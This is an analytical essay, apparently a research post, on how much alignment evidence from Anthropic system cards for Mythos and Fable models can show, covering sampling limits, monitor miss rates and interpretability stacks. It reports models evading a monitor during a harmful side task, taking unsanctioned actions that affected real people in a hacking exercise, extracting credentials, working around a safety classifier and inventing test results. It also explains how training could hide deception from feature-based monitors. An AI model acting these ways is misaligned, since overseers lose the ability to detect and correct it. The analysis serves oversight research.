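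Direct tests can also miss behaviour that a model deliberately makes rare. In one experiment for the September card, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. It took the action less than 1% of the time when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a way to produce it. In three settings where it had to find its own randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This suggests the model can't easily carry out such a strategy unaided. But zero cases in 4,000 samples rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,300, and Anthropic notes that a model is harder to catch if it acts less often than it intends.

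Monitoring a model in use provides far more cases than testing, but monitors miss some of them. In another experiment, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task on a Linux machine without alerting a monitor. With extended reasoning off and the most effective prompt, the model completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and it did so undetected in about 22% of all attempts. The monitor missed more than two in five of the completed side tasks. If monitoring in ordinary use missed the same share, a recorded rate of 0.01% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.018%.

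The choice of setting can matter more than the number of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had correctly found in June that the model "sometimes" acted recklessly, but an overseer could not have inferred a rate near 21% in this setting from that finding. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

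### When a simpler model is closer to the truth

A summed bound can make an accurate top-level claim look unreliable. For the small transformers of Gross and colleagues, the claim "this network outputs the largest number" is right 99.92% of the time on average. If someone reaches that claim through a middle model that disagrees with the network half the time, the claim also disagrees with the middle model about half the time. The two error rates add up to about 1, so the bound is vacuous, even though the claim is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

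A simpler model can also be more accurate than its ground model if the ground model is only an estimate. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.02 in each of two rooms, but 100 trial moves per room give estimates of 0 and 0.04. Merging the rooms gives an estimate of 0.02, the true value. For a neural network, the ground model is the network itself, so no interpretation can be more accurate. But researchers still use a sample to estimate how often the network misbehaves, and pooling similar cases can improve that estimate.

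The summed bound holds in both examples because it is only an upper limit. Researchers need an end-to-end check or other evidence to show that the top model's error is smaller than the bound.

### Separate lines of evidence

Evidence from separate methods can support a claim even if no single chain is strong enough. If two methods each miss 10% of deceptions and their failures are independent, only 1% of deceptions get past both, but this rises to 5.5% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

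The Mythos Preview card shows that such agreement is hard to judge. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and an "activation verbalizer", which writes a text summary of an activation. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched another program's memory for them. Features for security risks became active, and the verbalizer described an attempt to extract secrets.

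In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, but the verbalizer's text presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers these results compatible, because a network can represent that it is getting around a check without representing this as wrong. That may well be right, but then the two methods agree only after someone interprets their results.

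Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details, and it treats a concept as well supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. But repetition isn't independent evidence if the verbalizer makes the same mistake each time. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that Anthropic does not report results from the card's two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. A comparison would be most useful in those episodes.

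Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader safety argument, concluding that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, which concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. Each claim is weaker than the conclusion, with a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and this could weaken the evidence from both earlier models and the current assessment.

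### Training against an interpretation

A link can stop being accurate because people act on it. Suppose a network deceives its user whenever f + r is greater than 1, where f is the part of a signal that a "deception" feature captures and r is the part it misses. At first, f is 1.2 and r is 0.1. If training penalises f, the network could learn to be honest, but it could also end up with f = 0 and r = 1.3, in which case it would still deceive its user while the feature was inactive.

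This could happen with real interpretations, since the features of even large transcoders fail to reconstruct a substantial part of a network's activity. Tests run before the training would not reveal the problem, because the link was accurate then.

Anthropic monitored features while training Mythos Preview and sometimes fixed problems this revealed, but it never used the features as a direct training signal. This avoids the strongest pressure on the network to develop behaviour that the features miss. Some pressure remains if developers keep changing the training until the features no longer show a problem. They can reduce the risk by reserving some interpretability tools for the final assessment. They can also repeat the tests of each link after training, including tests that disturb the parts the features leave out.

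### A pre-release assessment from September 2026

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good test of the argument, because Anthropic used interpretability to check whether its alignment assessment was reliable. Its main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and writes an explanation of it. The stack leading to the verdict has these links:

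| Link | How Anthropic made it | Test reported in the interpretability section |
|---|---|---|
| Final model to early snapshot | Took all activations from an early version of the model | None |
| Activations to text | Applied the natural language autoencoder | No error rate, but two worked examples |
| Text to findings | Had a Claude-based investigator look for differences between the text and the model's words or actions | Human review of flagged behaviours |
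| Findings to patterns | Had Claude group the findings | Human review of the groups |
| Patterns to verdict | Judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern | Comparison with patterns in earlier models |

The top-level claim is fairly vague because "significant" leaves room for judgement. The human reviews could catch a bad grouping or a far-fetched finding, but a reviewer who relies on the generated text can't tell whether it describes the activations correctly. Anthropic cites a 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues for the method.

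The browser game provides a partial check. The autoencoder's text indicated that the model had never run the simulation, and the session confirms this because the model had no tools for running code. The text also indicated that the model represented its report as false when it wrote it, which the session can't confirm.

The other example is a simulated conversation in which a user became dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, while the autoencoder's text repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a role-play or a test. This passage offers some support for the autoencoder's text, but it comes from a different point in the conversation.

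None of these tests gives a probability, so there are no errors to add. The cases are also a poor match for the claim, because the investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A claim about hidden misalignment has to cover transcripts that looked harmless too. This should be less of a problem for the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, because the pipeline behind it used transcripts from the behavioural audit.

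For rare harms, the card's direct evidence is stronger than its stack of interpretations. The automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations of the model. If each counts as one independent trial, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 trials has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 has only a 34% chance. Most investigations contain many conversations, which raises these chances, though an AI investigator's scenarios may not resemble ordinary use.

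A stack of interpretations is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. One confirmed case shows that the model sometimes invents test results, and a reviewer can confirm the case from the session even if the autoencoder is often wrong. Showing that the model never hides anything important from its users would require every step in the stack to be accurate, including in conversations that nobody has examined.
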